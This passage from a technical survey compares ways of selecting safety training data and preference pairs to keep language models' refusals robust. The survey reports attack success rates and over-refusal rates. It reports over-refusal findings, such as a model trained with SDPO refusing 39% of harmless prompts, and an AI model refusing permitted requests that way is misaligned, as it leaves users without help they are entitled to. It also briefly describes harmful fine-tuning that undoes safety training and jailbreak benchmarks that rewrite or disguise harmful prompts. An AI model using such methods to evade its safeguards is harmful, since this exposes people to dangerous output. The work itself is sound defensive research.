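1. Train the model for four passes on a random 5% of the pool, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Save a copy after each pass.
2. Compute every candidate's gradient at each saved copy, adjusted for Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the step for each weight. Compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
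3. Compare each candidate with the average gradient of the target examples, and add up the similarities over the four copies.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest totals. If the skill has several subtasks, a candidate counts by its best one.

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on their length. Short answers tend to have longer gradients, so a plain dot product gives them higher scores, and Xia and colleagues found that this made the selected data markedly worse. In the example above, doubling A's gradient to (2, 4) would double its dot product to 8 but leave its cosine at 0.8. Using cosine similarity probably matters for safety data too, since refusals range from one sentence to a paragraph.

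Xia and colleagues tested LESS on three models and three tests of general skills, using a pool of about 270,000 examples. The 5% that LESS chose beat a random 5% in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full pool in five. Most of the gain over random choice disappeared when they took gradients from a model without the initial short training run. The average score fell from 49.3 to 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random choice.

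Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU. After that, choosing data for a new target set took less than a minute. Gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model were also used to choose data for a 13-billion-parameter model and a model from another family.

None of these tests measured safety, and two of the limits that Xia and colleagues describe could be worse in safety fine-tuning. LESS assumes that the effects of examples add up, so it can fill a subset with near-copies. It also selects examples only for lowering the loss on the target answers, so if those answers all open with a stock apology, it may favour examples that teach the apology.

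### Pharmacist: selecting for refusals that last

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a harder problem, because a customer's data may contain harmful examples that undo the safety training. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, choose safety examples with such an attack in mind. They start with 200 harmful prompts, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. The safe versions form the validation set and the harmful versions serve to simulate an attack. The selector then learns a score $w_i$ for every example in the safety pool:

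1. Draw a small batch of safety examples and convert their scores into positive weights $\gamma_i$, with higher scores giving larger weights.
2. Take one training step on the batch, counting each example according to its weight.
3. Take a step that makes the harmful answers more likely. This is the simulated attack.
4. Measure the loss on the safe answers, and adjust the scores in the direction that would have made this loss lower.
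5. Return the model to its starting point and repeat with a new batch.

At the end, the examples with the highest scores form the subset. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_{w}\ f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \gamma_i(w)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $f$ is the loss on the safe answers, $h$ is the loss on the harmful ones and $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated attack.

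Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion every time a score changed, so Liu and colleagues make two approximations. They replace the full training run with the single step in the list above, starting from a model already trained for 200 steps on the whole pool. They also substitute a constant for a second-order term that describes how the attack would change as the safety training changes.

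What remains is close to the dot product from before. Write $\tilde\theta$ for the model after the simulated attack and $\theta_0$ for the starting point. An example's score rises if

$$u_i = (1-\alpha)\; \nabla \ell_i(\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(\tilde\theta)$$

is higher than the weighted average of the others. So Pharmacist favours examples whose gradients would repair the model after one harmful step. The real attacks in the experiments were much longer, at about 2,000 steps.

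### What Pharmacist gains

Liu and colleagues trained base models on safety examples alone, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 task examples, mostly maths problems, with a share of harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the ASR after this fine-tuning. The Llama 2 figures are averages over five attacks, in which 0% to 30% of the task data was harmful. For Gemma and Qwen, 10% of it was harmful. The safety subsets contained 5,000 of the 11,604 examples in BeaverTails or 2,500 of the 5,018 in RepNoise-Refusal. TaskVary selects the safety examples least similar to the customer's task.

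| Safety data | Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails | Gemma 2 9B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B, BeaverTails | Llama 2 7B, RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.08% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 25.92% |
| Random | 65.12% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 29.52% |
| TaskVary | 76.72% | 77.2% | 75.1% | 29.28% |
| Pharmacist | 61.58% | 61.0% | 57.6% | 25.88% |

Pharmacist beat random selection by 3 to 4 points in every column. It roughly matched the full pool on Llama 2, but the full pool did better on Gemma and Qwen. Pharmacist kept a bit under half of its pool, whereas Yin and colleagues kept less than 2% of theirs.

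Llama 2 still answered 55.7% of harmful prompts unsafely after safety training on Pharmacist's BeaverTails subset and then fine-tuning on maths with no harmful examples. With the RepNoise-Refusal pool instead of BeaverTails, the figure was 2.2%. Changing the pool made a far larger difference than changing the selector.

The gain over random choice also depends on the settings. Pharmacist's 61.3% on Llama 2 with 10% harmful data came from $\alpha = 0.1$. Five other values of $\alpha$ gave scores between 63.9% and 66.3%, and three of those were worse than the 65.1% for random choice. Taken literally, the formula for $u_i$ multiplies everything by zero when $\alpha = 1$, so the selector should learn nothing, yet that run had the second-best score, 63.9%. A gap of about a point from the random baseline could therefore easily be chance. Changing the batch size was similarly unpredictable, with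 scores between 58.7% and 66.2%.

Pharmacist consistently beats random choice across tasks, attacks and training methods. But Liu and colleagues don't report results for more than one random subset, and if they reused an unusually poor one, Pharmacist would have looked better in many of these comparisons.

Another weakness of learned weights is that a few examples can take much of the total. In SEAL, a related selector for task data, Shi and colleagues found that the top 5% of examples took 42% of the weight, which left most of the rest with weights near zero and no reliable order. If the same happened in Pharmacist, its ranking would be least reliable around the middle of the pool, where the cutoff for keeping 43% of the examples falls.

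Selection took 3.87 hours. Training on the subset and then on the task brought the total to 5.46 hours, compared with 3.31 hours when using every example. Each safety-training run on the subset saves 1.72 hours, so the total time saved exceeds the selection time on the third run. This can happen sooner with slower training methods designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. One of these, RepNoise, took 9.96 hours on the full pool and 4.30 on the subset, so a single run saved more time than selection took.

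Liu and colleagues suggest sharing the curated subset so that others can use it on different models without repeating the selection. Their own tests on Gemma and Qwen don't directly support this, because they selected a new subset with each model. Subsets chosen with LESS transferred between models, which is a reason to think Pharmacist's might too.

### Should safety data resemble the later task?

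TaskVary did very badly on BeaverTails, but Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result when they introduced it in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They argue that refusals last longer if the safety data is unlike whatever the model learns next. Their explanation is that a model trained on a narrow range of safety data overfits to it, and later training on similar material then overwrites what it learned.

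They used a language model's internal representations to compare each safety example with the later training data, then built separate subsets of the most similar, least similar and randomly chosen examples. They mixed each subset with 52,000 ordinary conversations and trained a base model on the mixture. They then fine-tuned that model on either Alpaca, conversation summaries from SAMSum, 100 harmless requests for lists, or 100 harmful examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with 5,000 safety examples. Each pair lists the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 first and the 13-billion-parameter version second.

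| Later training data | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7% / 52.8% | 41.3% / 53.3% | 39.7% / 48.7% | 32.3% / 38.0% |
| SAMSum | 39.0% / 80.3% | 36.7% / 76.3% | 35.7% / 70.0% | 29.7% / 53.3% |
| Lists | 74.3% / 70.3% | 72.7% / 69.7% | 71.7% / 67.3% | 69.7% / 67.7% |
| Harmful examples | 67.0% / 80.7% | 66.7% / 78.3% | 69.7% / 76.3% | 64.0% / 73.3% |

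Most of the differences on the smaller model are only a point or two. But across four models, four later datasets and two subset sizes, the least similar examples beat the random ones in 30 of 32 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one.

On the smaller Llama, all three subsets gave almost the same ASR before the later fine-tuning, about 7% with 5,000 examples and 21% with 1,000, so the choice of examples affected only how long the refusals lasted. On the larger Llama, the least similar examples gave a lower ASR even before the later fine-tuning, so part of their advantage did not come from durability. Training on the full pool of 7,774 examples was safer than training on any subset in seven of the eight cases in the table.

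Both teams tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, so the choice of model can't explain why they disagree. The attack can't explain it either, because TaskVary did worse than random choice in Liu and colleagues' experiment even when the later data contained no harmful examples. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 76.0%, against 59.7% for random choice, and adding harmful examples barely changed TaskVary's rate.

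The pool is a better explanation. Hsiung and colleagues took the prompts from BeaverTails but replaced the answers with ones from Llama 2's chat version, which refuses clearly and uniformly. Liu and colleagues report no such replacement for their BeaverTails pool. If a pool mixes clear refusals with vague or even harmful answers, a selector based only on similarity to maths problems may pick many bad examples. TaskVary matched random choice on RepNoise-Refusal, which fits this explanation, but even there it did not show the advantage that Hsiung and colleagues found.

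The training differed too. Hsiung and colleagues' model learned to hold a conversation from 52,000 other examples. Liu and colleagues' model learned only from the safety set, over 20 passes, so odd examples could do more damage.

Liu and colleagues may not have run quite the same selector as Hsiung and colleagues either. They report that TaskVary's selection took 20 seconds and 0.73 GB of memory. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB in the usual format, so they probably measured similarity with a much smaller model than Hsiung and colleagues did.

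The answer may also depend on when the model sees the safety data. In both of these studies, safety training came before task training. When Chen and colleagues mixed safety examples into the task data for SPARD, examples more similar to the task worked better, until they were nearly identical to it in topic. In that setting, safety examples can correct the model during task training, and ones that resemble the task may correct it where it is changing most.

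Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, also used safety examples during task training, but chose them by comparing gradients instead of topics. Their method, DualSelect, picks safety examples that the model currently handles badly and whose gradients point against those of the task. It adds a fraction of the chosen examples' average gradient to every training step. It chooses again at each pass through the data, because the conflicts between gradients change as the model does.

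To isolate the effect of choosing safety examples, one experiment kept the task examples fixed and varied only the safety examples. A judge compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so a score of 50% means no difference in safety. Models scored 88.0% with safety examples whose gradients conflicted with the task's, 83.9% with examples whose gradients agreed, and 80.8% with random examples. The method uses these examples to steer training, not to replace a safety set, so the result may not carry over to choosing a subset once and training on it.

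It also doesn't contradict SPARD, because two examples can have similar topics but opposing gradients. Suppose the task data teaches a model to answer chemistry questions in full. A refusal of a dangerous chemistry question would have similar wording to the task data but push the model the other way. Nobody has yet tested topic and gradient similarity on one clean pool, with the safety data given first in some runs and mixed into the task data in others.

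### DataRx: what the model is missing

Noisy pools also matter in DataRx, a selector that Zhang and colleagues designed for developers who mix a few safety examples into task data. It predicts an example's effect without gradients, by comparing the answer in the pool with the model's current answer. It favours requests that the model doesn't yet refuse.

DataRx first needs a way to measure refusal. Zhang and colleagues take 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with harmful answers, run them through the model, and average the internal states of each group at every layer. This gives a refusal centre $C_r$ and a compliance centre $C_c$. For a request with an answer, $d$, let $h(d)$ be the model's internal state after the last token. Its refusal score at one layer is

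$$s(d) = \cos(h(d), C_r) - \cos(h(d), C_c)$$

and $R(d)$ is the average over all layers. The model then answers each request in the safety pool, and DataRx ranks the examples by

$$\text{SAS} = R(\text{request with the pool's answer}) - R(\text{request with the model's own answer})$$

When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, one model called the question thought-provoking and gave an answer that scored −0.10. The pool's answer, a plain refusal, scored 0.14. The example's score is the difference, 0.24, which puts it near the top of the ranking. The model already refused a question about robbing the Louvre, so that example scores −0.02. Bad data also ranks low. In one candidate, the user wants to slip an insect into someone's food and the supposedly safe answer starts to explain how, so the example scores −0.27.

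A preliminary test supports the idea. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. On all three models, training on the requests the model had answered led to a lower ASR than training on those it had refused. Since the refusals were identical, the difference must come from the requests.

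The main experiment used three chat models, seven tasks and two pools, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR). The refusal quotas follow Pham and colleagues' method.

| Pool and model | No safety data | Random | Refusal quotas | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
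| BeaverTails, Mistral | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Aegis, Mistral | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |

The headline drop from 59.2% to 13.7% is mostly due to a bad baseline. Random BeaverTails examples made Llama 3 almost three times as likely to answer harmful prompts as it was with no safety data. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, but the random baseline has no such restriction. Refusal quotas are the fairer comparison. Against them, DataRx's gain on Llama 3 is 14 points with BeaverTails but less than 2 with Aegis.

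As with Pharmacist, the choice of pool often mattered more than the choice of selector. Training on random examples from Aegis made Llama 3 and Mistral safer than training on the examples DataRx chose from BeaverTails. For Qwen, the random Aegis examples were only slightly worse. A developer with a choice of pools should probably compare them before building a selector.

Comparing the two answers works better than only looking for clear refusals. When Zhang and colleagues ranked examples only by the refusal score of the pool's answer, the ASR was 0.9 to 5.1 points higher in all six combinations of model and pool. The exact size of DataRx's advantage is less certain, because the paper gives its ASR for Llama 3 with BeaverTails as 13.70% in one table and 17.19% in another.

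DataRx is much simpler than a gradient method because it only requires running the model once on each request and reading the results. Like LESS, though, it can fill a subset with near-copies, and it adds only refusals. In tests with different amounts of safety data, lower ASRs generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest.

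## Choosing preference pairs

In a preference pair for safety training, the preferred answer typically declines a harmful request and the other answer helps with it. A selection method can therefore use the difference between the two answers, which is impossible when each example has only one answer.

### The DPO margin

Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and keeps a frozen copy of it, called the reference. Let $P_\theta$ be the probabilities from the model in training and $P_{\text{ref}}$ those from the frozen copy. For a prompt $x$ with better answer $y^+$ and worse answer $y^-$, the margin is

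$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

and the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The constant $\beta$ is often 0.1. When training begins, the two models are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the better answer by 10 and lowers that of the worse answer by 10, the margin becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. If both log-probabilities had instead moved 10 in the opposite direction, the margin would be −2 and the loss 2.13.

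The margin measures how far the model has moved from where it started, not which answer it is now more likely to give. If the harmful answer started out a trillion times as likely as the refusal, it would still be about 2,000 times as likely at a margin of 2.

The margin also affects how much each pair changes the weights, because the gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Pairs the model has learned therefore contribute less to the update than pairs it gets wrong.

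A pair has a direction as well as a strength. Let $h(x,y)$ be the model's internal state for an answer, averaged over its tokens. The difference vector

$$z = h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)$$

points from the worse answer towards the better one. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, argue that the margin is approximately $w\cdot z$, where $w$ is the direction in which the model's implied reward rises. This assumes that $w$ is about the same for similar pairs. In a made-up model with two internal numbers, a pair about violence might have the difference vector (2, 0) and a pair about fraud (0, 2). Both have length 2, so a selector that records only strength can't distinguish them from two copies of the violence pair.

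### Should the pairs be easy or hard?

Two methods for selecting preference pairs treat difficulty in opposite ways. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that overly hard pairs exceed what a model can learn and make the model worse. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the hardest pairs and reports gains.

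The two papers measure difficulty in nearly the same way. Gao and colleagues split the pool in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each pair's loss under the model not trained on it. They repeat this three times and count pairs with a high average loss as hard. Qi and colleagues use a "reward gap", which is the margin $m$ computed with an existing DPO-trained model and the same model before DPO, and a small gap means a hard pair. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a larger margin means a lower DPO loss, so with the same models the two measures would give almost the same ranking.

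Gao and colleagues' selector, SDPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a general set of about 61,000 pairs, and trains on it from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, a Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.9% with SDPO and 12.5% with ordinary DPO. A Llama 3 model's was 25.3% with SDPO and 15.5% with ordinary DPO. Part of the gain may come from longer answers, which SDPO tends to favour. Larger models could train on more of the hard pairs. On a second pool, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

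In the easiest pairs, the worse answer is babyish chatter full of giggling. Pairs near the point where training starts to make the model worse involve long sums or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, with the babyish answer marked as better. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% and saw no improvement, so they concluded that mislabelling isn't the main problem. But flipping all of those labels also corrupts the correct ones, so the test can't rule out a harmful minority of bad labels.

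Dropping hard pairs can also weaken a skill. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, was 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after SDPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing maths pairs and to correct answers given in the wrong format.

Qi and colleagues kept only the hardest 10% of pairs from four general preference sets. Models trained on these pairs had length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 about 1 point higher than models trained on a random 10%, and they matched or beat models trained on the full set. SDPO did no better than random selection in any of the four comparisons, but Qi and colleagues limited it to the same 10%. Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones and hurts the result, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how SDPO performs at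 its intended subset size.

The mathematical argument for small gaps is also incomplete. Qi and colleagues correctly reason that a pair with a gap near zero gets a larger gradient than one with a large positive gap. But the gradient factor keeps growing as the gap goes below zero, and their selector ranks gaps by signed value, so it picks the pairs with the most negative gaps first. In those pairs, the selector's model favours the answer marked as worse. Some may be useful corrections and others may be labelling mistakes, and the gap doesn't show which are which.

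Neither experiment tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. Gao and colleagues report no safety test, and Qi and colleagues tested safety only for reward models, which score answers rather than write them. On RewardBench's safety section, a reward model trained on the 10% they selected preferred the right answer more often than one trained on a random 10% or on the full data, for all four datasets. On the Skywork dataset, for example, accuracy was 84.5% with the selected 10%, 77.8% with a random 10% and 80.1% with the full data. The size of the subset also mattered a lot. On another dataset, SHP, safety accuracy was 80.6% with the hardest 10% but 61.8% with the hardest 5%.

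Some developers of safety data discard close pairs, measuring closeness by the gap between judges' scores instead of the DPO margin. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) drops pairs whose two answers are almost equally safe, as well as pairs whose better answer is unsafe. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge rated safety in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The developers kept a pair only if the better answer scored above 3 and led by at least 1, and if neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Because the scores are whole numbers, the required lead removes only ties, and a pair scored 5 and 4 still qualifies.

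A judge's gap differs from a model's margin, so these filters don't settle the dispute. Gao and colleagues found that neither GPT-4's ratings nor a reward model's scores reliably separated easy pairs from hard ones. A judge would rate a refusal and a bomb recipe far apart, but the pair may be hard for a model if the request is well disguised. Dropping such a pair as too hard could remove an example the model needs.

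### DOG-DPO: covering directions

DOG-DPO selects preference pairs for both strength and variety. It computes a difference vector for each pair and chooses a subset whose vectors cover many directions. This is a version of the coverage idea behind LIS and SPARD.

The pool combines five safety datasets with about 259,000 pairs. The largest, CValues-English, has about 130,600 and serves as the anchor. Zhang and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the 50 directions along which its difference vectors vary most. The strongest of these correspond to themes such as refusing fraud or refusing to plan violent crime. For each of the other datasets, they find its main directions and remove whatever the anchor's directions already cover, which leaves what is specific to that dataset. For example, in a dataset for defending against disguised attacks, the strongest remaining direction involves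 harmful requests hidden in Python code.

Each pair then gets a feature vector $\phi$, which contains the square of its difference vector's coordinate along every direction. The pair's strength $q$ is the length of $\phi$. For two pairs, the selector builds the table

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1q_2K \\ q_1q_2K & q_2^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det L = q_1^2q_2^2\,(1-K^2)$$

where $K$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

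$$K = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The constant $s$ sets how quickly it falls. With $s = 1$, suppose the subset already contains a pair with the features (2, 0):

| Candidate's features | Strength | Similarity $K$ | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.02 | 16.0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| (2, 0.2) | 2.01 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

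The exact copy gives a determinant of zero however strong it is, because the two rows of the table become identical. The near-copy in the third row scores lower than a pair that is a quarter as strong but covers something new. A single duplicate also makes the determinant of a larger subset zero.

The selector adds one pair at a time. If $g$ is the amount by which a candidate would raise the logarithm of the determinant, its score is

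$$\theta q + (1-\theta)g$$

with $\theta = 0.1$, which gives a small extra weight to strength. A tiny constant keeps the logarithm finite when the determinant is zero.

This method loses some information about direction. Squaring removes the sign, so a pair with its labels reversed has exactly the same features along the anchor's directions as the correct pair. The similarity also depends on distance rather than angle, so with $s = 1$, the features (2, 0) and (6, 0) would count as almost unrelated, although they point the same way.

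Another step could work against rare cases. To keep odd or noisy pairs from dominating, Zhang and colleagues multiply the features specific to a dataset by a typicality weight

$$w_{\text{typ}} = e^{-D^2/2}$$

where $D$ is the pair's distance from the dataset's average, measured relative to how much the data normally varies in each direction. A pair at distance 1 keeps 61% of its value, and one at distance 3 keeps about 1%. With many directions, even ordinary pairs are far from the average. With ten, the average squared distance is about 10, which gives a weight of 0.007. Zhang and colleagues note that the weight pushes most pairs towards zero. An unusual pair is hit hardest, whether it is unusual because someone mislabelled it or because it shows a rare kind of harm. The anchor's directions have no such weight, so a rare case can still be chosen if it stands out along one of those.

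### Results with 30,000 pairs

Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs, 11.6% of the pool, and trained two small chat models on them. Both models already had some safety training. Robustness in the table is 1 minus the average attack success rate (ASR) on four tests, and the over-refusal figures come from XSTest. DEITA uses a language model to grade examples for quality and complexity, and RM-RS uses a reward model's scores.

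| Training pairs | Robustness, Llama 3.2 3B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.2 3B | Robustness, Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7460 | 12.8% | 0.6155 |
| Random | 0.8113 | 16.0% | 0.6920 |
| DEITA | 0.8286 | 11.9% | 0.6765 |
| K-means clusters | 0.8983 | 15.7% | 0.7485 |
| SDPO | 0.9163 | 15.4% | 0.7888 |
| RM-RS | 0.9603 | 16.0% | 0.7165 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.9657 | 15.7% | 0.7725 |
| All 259,000 | 0.9768 | 16.3% | 0.7438 |

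Llama fine-tuned on DOG-DPO's subset has an average attack success rate of 3.4%, compared with 18.9% for random pairs and 2.3% for the full pool. The subset causes no more over-refusal than random pairs. It falls further behind the full pool on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scoring 0.589 against 0.638.

DOG-DPO beats random choice by a wide margin, but RM-RS comes within about half a point of it on Llama. RM-RS falls well behind on Gemma, and also on Llama with 10,000 pairs (0.8560 against 0.9563). The training configuration lists a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

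DOG-DPO also saves time. For the Llama model, extracting the difference vectors took 24 minutes, the remaining selection steps took 15 seconds, and training on the selected pairs took 90 minutes. Training on the whole pool took 12.9 hours.

On a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, DEITA's quality ranking did worse than random choice on all four tests. On AutoDAN, which rewrites harmful prompts to get past refusals, the ASR was 6.5% after training on random pairs, 24.4% with DEITA's pairs and 0.2% with DOG-DPO's. This is probably because plain refusals are short and simple, so a judge that rewards complexity ranks them low. DEITA's low over-refusal on the smaller models fits this explanation, since models trained on its subsets seem to have learned less refusal of any kind.

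SDPO had the opposite problem on this model. Its ASR was 0% on three of the four tests, but the model refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Easy pairs don't always cause over-refusal, since the smaller Llama refused no more on XSTest after training with SDPO than with random pairs. But easy safety pairs probably have blatant requests and clear refusals, and training only on those does little to teach a model when not to refuse.

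Zhang and colleagues also varied $\theta$, the weight on strength. Selecting by strength alone ($\theta = 1$) raised the ASR from 2.9% to 21.4% on AutoDAN and from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak. They attribute this to a uniform set of easy pairs with large margins. Another variant also has no determinant but scores the shared and dataset-specific directions separately. It did much better, with a robustness on Llama of 0.9608, nearly the same as the full method's. Selecting by strength alone may therefore do badly partly because it adds the scores for all directions into one number, which the strongest direction can dominate. The determinant helped more on HarmBench when Zhang and colleagues graded answers by keywords, cutting the ASR from 23.5% to 9.0%.

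### Keeping the hard pairs for last

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that pairs with small margins are still useful if the training suits them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested one such training method on safety data. Their method, Staged-Competence, keeps the hard pairs and shows them to the model last.

They measure difficulty without running DPO first. The untrained model answers the prompt, and a small encoder turns that answer $\hat y$ and the pair's two answers into embeddings $e$. The score is

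$$\cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

A pair is easy if the model's answer already resembles the safe one. Kumar and colleagues sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal stages. Within each stage, training starts with only the easiest pairs, and half of the stage's pairs are available after a quarter of the steps. When a stage ends, the current model becomes the new reference. This resets every margin to zero, so all pairs in the next stage start with the full factor of 0.5.

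The experiments started with three models whose built-in refusals had been removed. On three outside tests, the models gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time after ordinary DPO and 9.9% of the time after Staged-Competence, averaged over the three models and three training runs each. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, but MMLU scores fell by 1 to 3 points.

The smaller sets contained a random 50% or 75% of the pairs from each stage, so the mix of easy and hard pairs stayed the same. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the three tests.

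| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

The staged method does better with 75% of the pairs than ordinary DPO does with all of them. This comparison changes both the training method and the amount of data, although Kumar and colleagues present the result as data efficiency. When the method is held fixed, removing a quarter of the pairs does not worsen Llama's results, but it makes Qwen four times as likely to answer harmfully. These are single runs, and Qwen's results vary a lot. In the main experiment, its rate of harmful answers on one test after ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

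Kumar and colleagues built a larger, more redundant pool of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, with about ten pairs for each prompt. With the staged method, 24.4% of Qwen's answers were harmful when it was trained on half the pairs, and 23.2% when it was trained on all of them. If the halves still included most of the prompts, the omitted pairs mainly repeated requests that remained.

The experiment suggests that hard safety pairs aren't necessarily harmful, at least once somebody has cleaned the labels. But it doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, because it never leaves out the hardest pairs.

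That cleaning removed most of the pairs. Kumar and colleagues had a model judge check every answer in 92,840 pairs from two popular datasets, and only 10,931 pairs (11.8%) had a safe better answer and an unsafe worse one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the answers marked as better were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the answers marked as worse were safe. In one pair, for example, the answer marked as worse is a refusal to give Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address.

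Pairs from the same two datasets make up 45% of DOG-DPO's pool. DOG-DPO's features can't detect reversed labels along the anchor's directions, so checking the labels first might improve its results. Checking might also improve the random baseline, and comparing the two methods on a cleaned pool would show how much of DOG-DPO's lead comes from avoiding bad pairs.

Kumar and colleagues also broke their results down by type of harm. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts from categories that each made up under 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% for the more common categories. The staged method reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. Not every rare category had a high rate, though. Prompts about child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of the training data, but the models gave no harmful answers to test prompts in that category after either kind of training.

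### Where the answers come from

A developer who generates new pairs can also choose who writes the answers. Using the strongest available model for the better answer seems sensible. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this for preference training in general, finding that results depend mainly on the quality of the better answer and much less on the quality of the worse one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found the opposite for safety. They took 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and built several sets of pairs that differed only in the source of the answers. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion weights on each set. The table gives the average ASR over the six models, calculated from their results. GPT-4o scored 100 answers per model from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

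| Better answer | Worse answer | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own, highest reward score | Model's own, lowest reward score | 14% |
| Best of 11 models | Worst of 11 models | 22% |
| Dataset's original | Dataset's original | 26% |
| Best of 6 similar-sized models | Worst of 6 similar-sized models | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55% |
| Dataset's original | Model's own | 57% |

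Pairs written entirely by the model itself gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for all six models. Similar sets built from general prompts made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the training loss. When GPT-4o wrote the better answers, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple classifier could also separate the better answers from the worse ones nearly perfectly. They conclude that the model learned to tell GPT-4o's style from its own, a difference unrelated to harm. The DPO formula makes this plausible. Once style alone has produced a large margin $m$, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero and training on the pair barely changes the model. The lowest ASRs came from sets that the classifier could separate moderately well, not from those it could barely separate.

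They couldn't identify the telltale feature. They tried three changes to the set that paired the dataset's better answers with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before the changes, 49% after they matched the answers' average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

Another weakness of the sets in the bottom three rows of the table is that they always mark the model's own answer as worse, without checking it. All six models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their answers were probably refusals, and marking a refusal as worse teaches a model to refuse less. The sets of answers from 6 or 11 models give a fairer comparison because a reward model picked the better answer. In that comparison, the advantage of the model's own answers shrinks from about 40 points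 to between 8 and 14.

Even that smaller advantage depends on how responses are graded. Under a keyword search for refusal phrases, the model's own answers did worse, with an average ASR of 54% against 36% for the best and worst answers from 11 models. GPT-4o's average harm score was still lower with the model's own answers, at 1.8 against 2.1. Models trained on their own answers may refuse in their own words, which a keyword search would miss.

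A large difference between two answers can come from the styles of the models that wrote them. DOG-DPO's strength score measures the size of the difference but not its cause. In a pool that mixes answers from many models, ranking by strength alone could fill the subset with pairs that differ mainly in style.

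## Removing ordinary examples that weaken refusals

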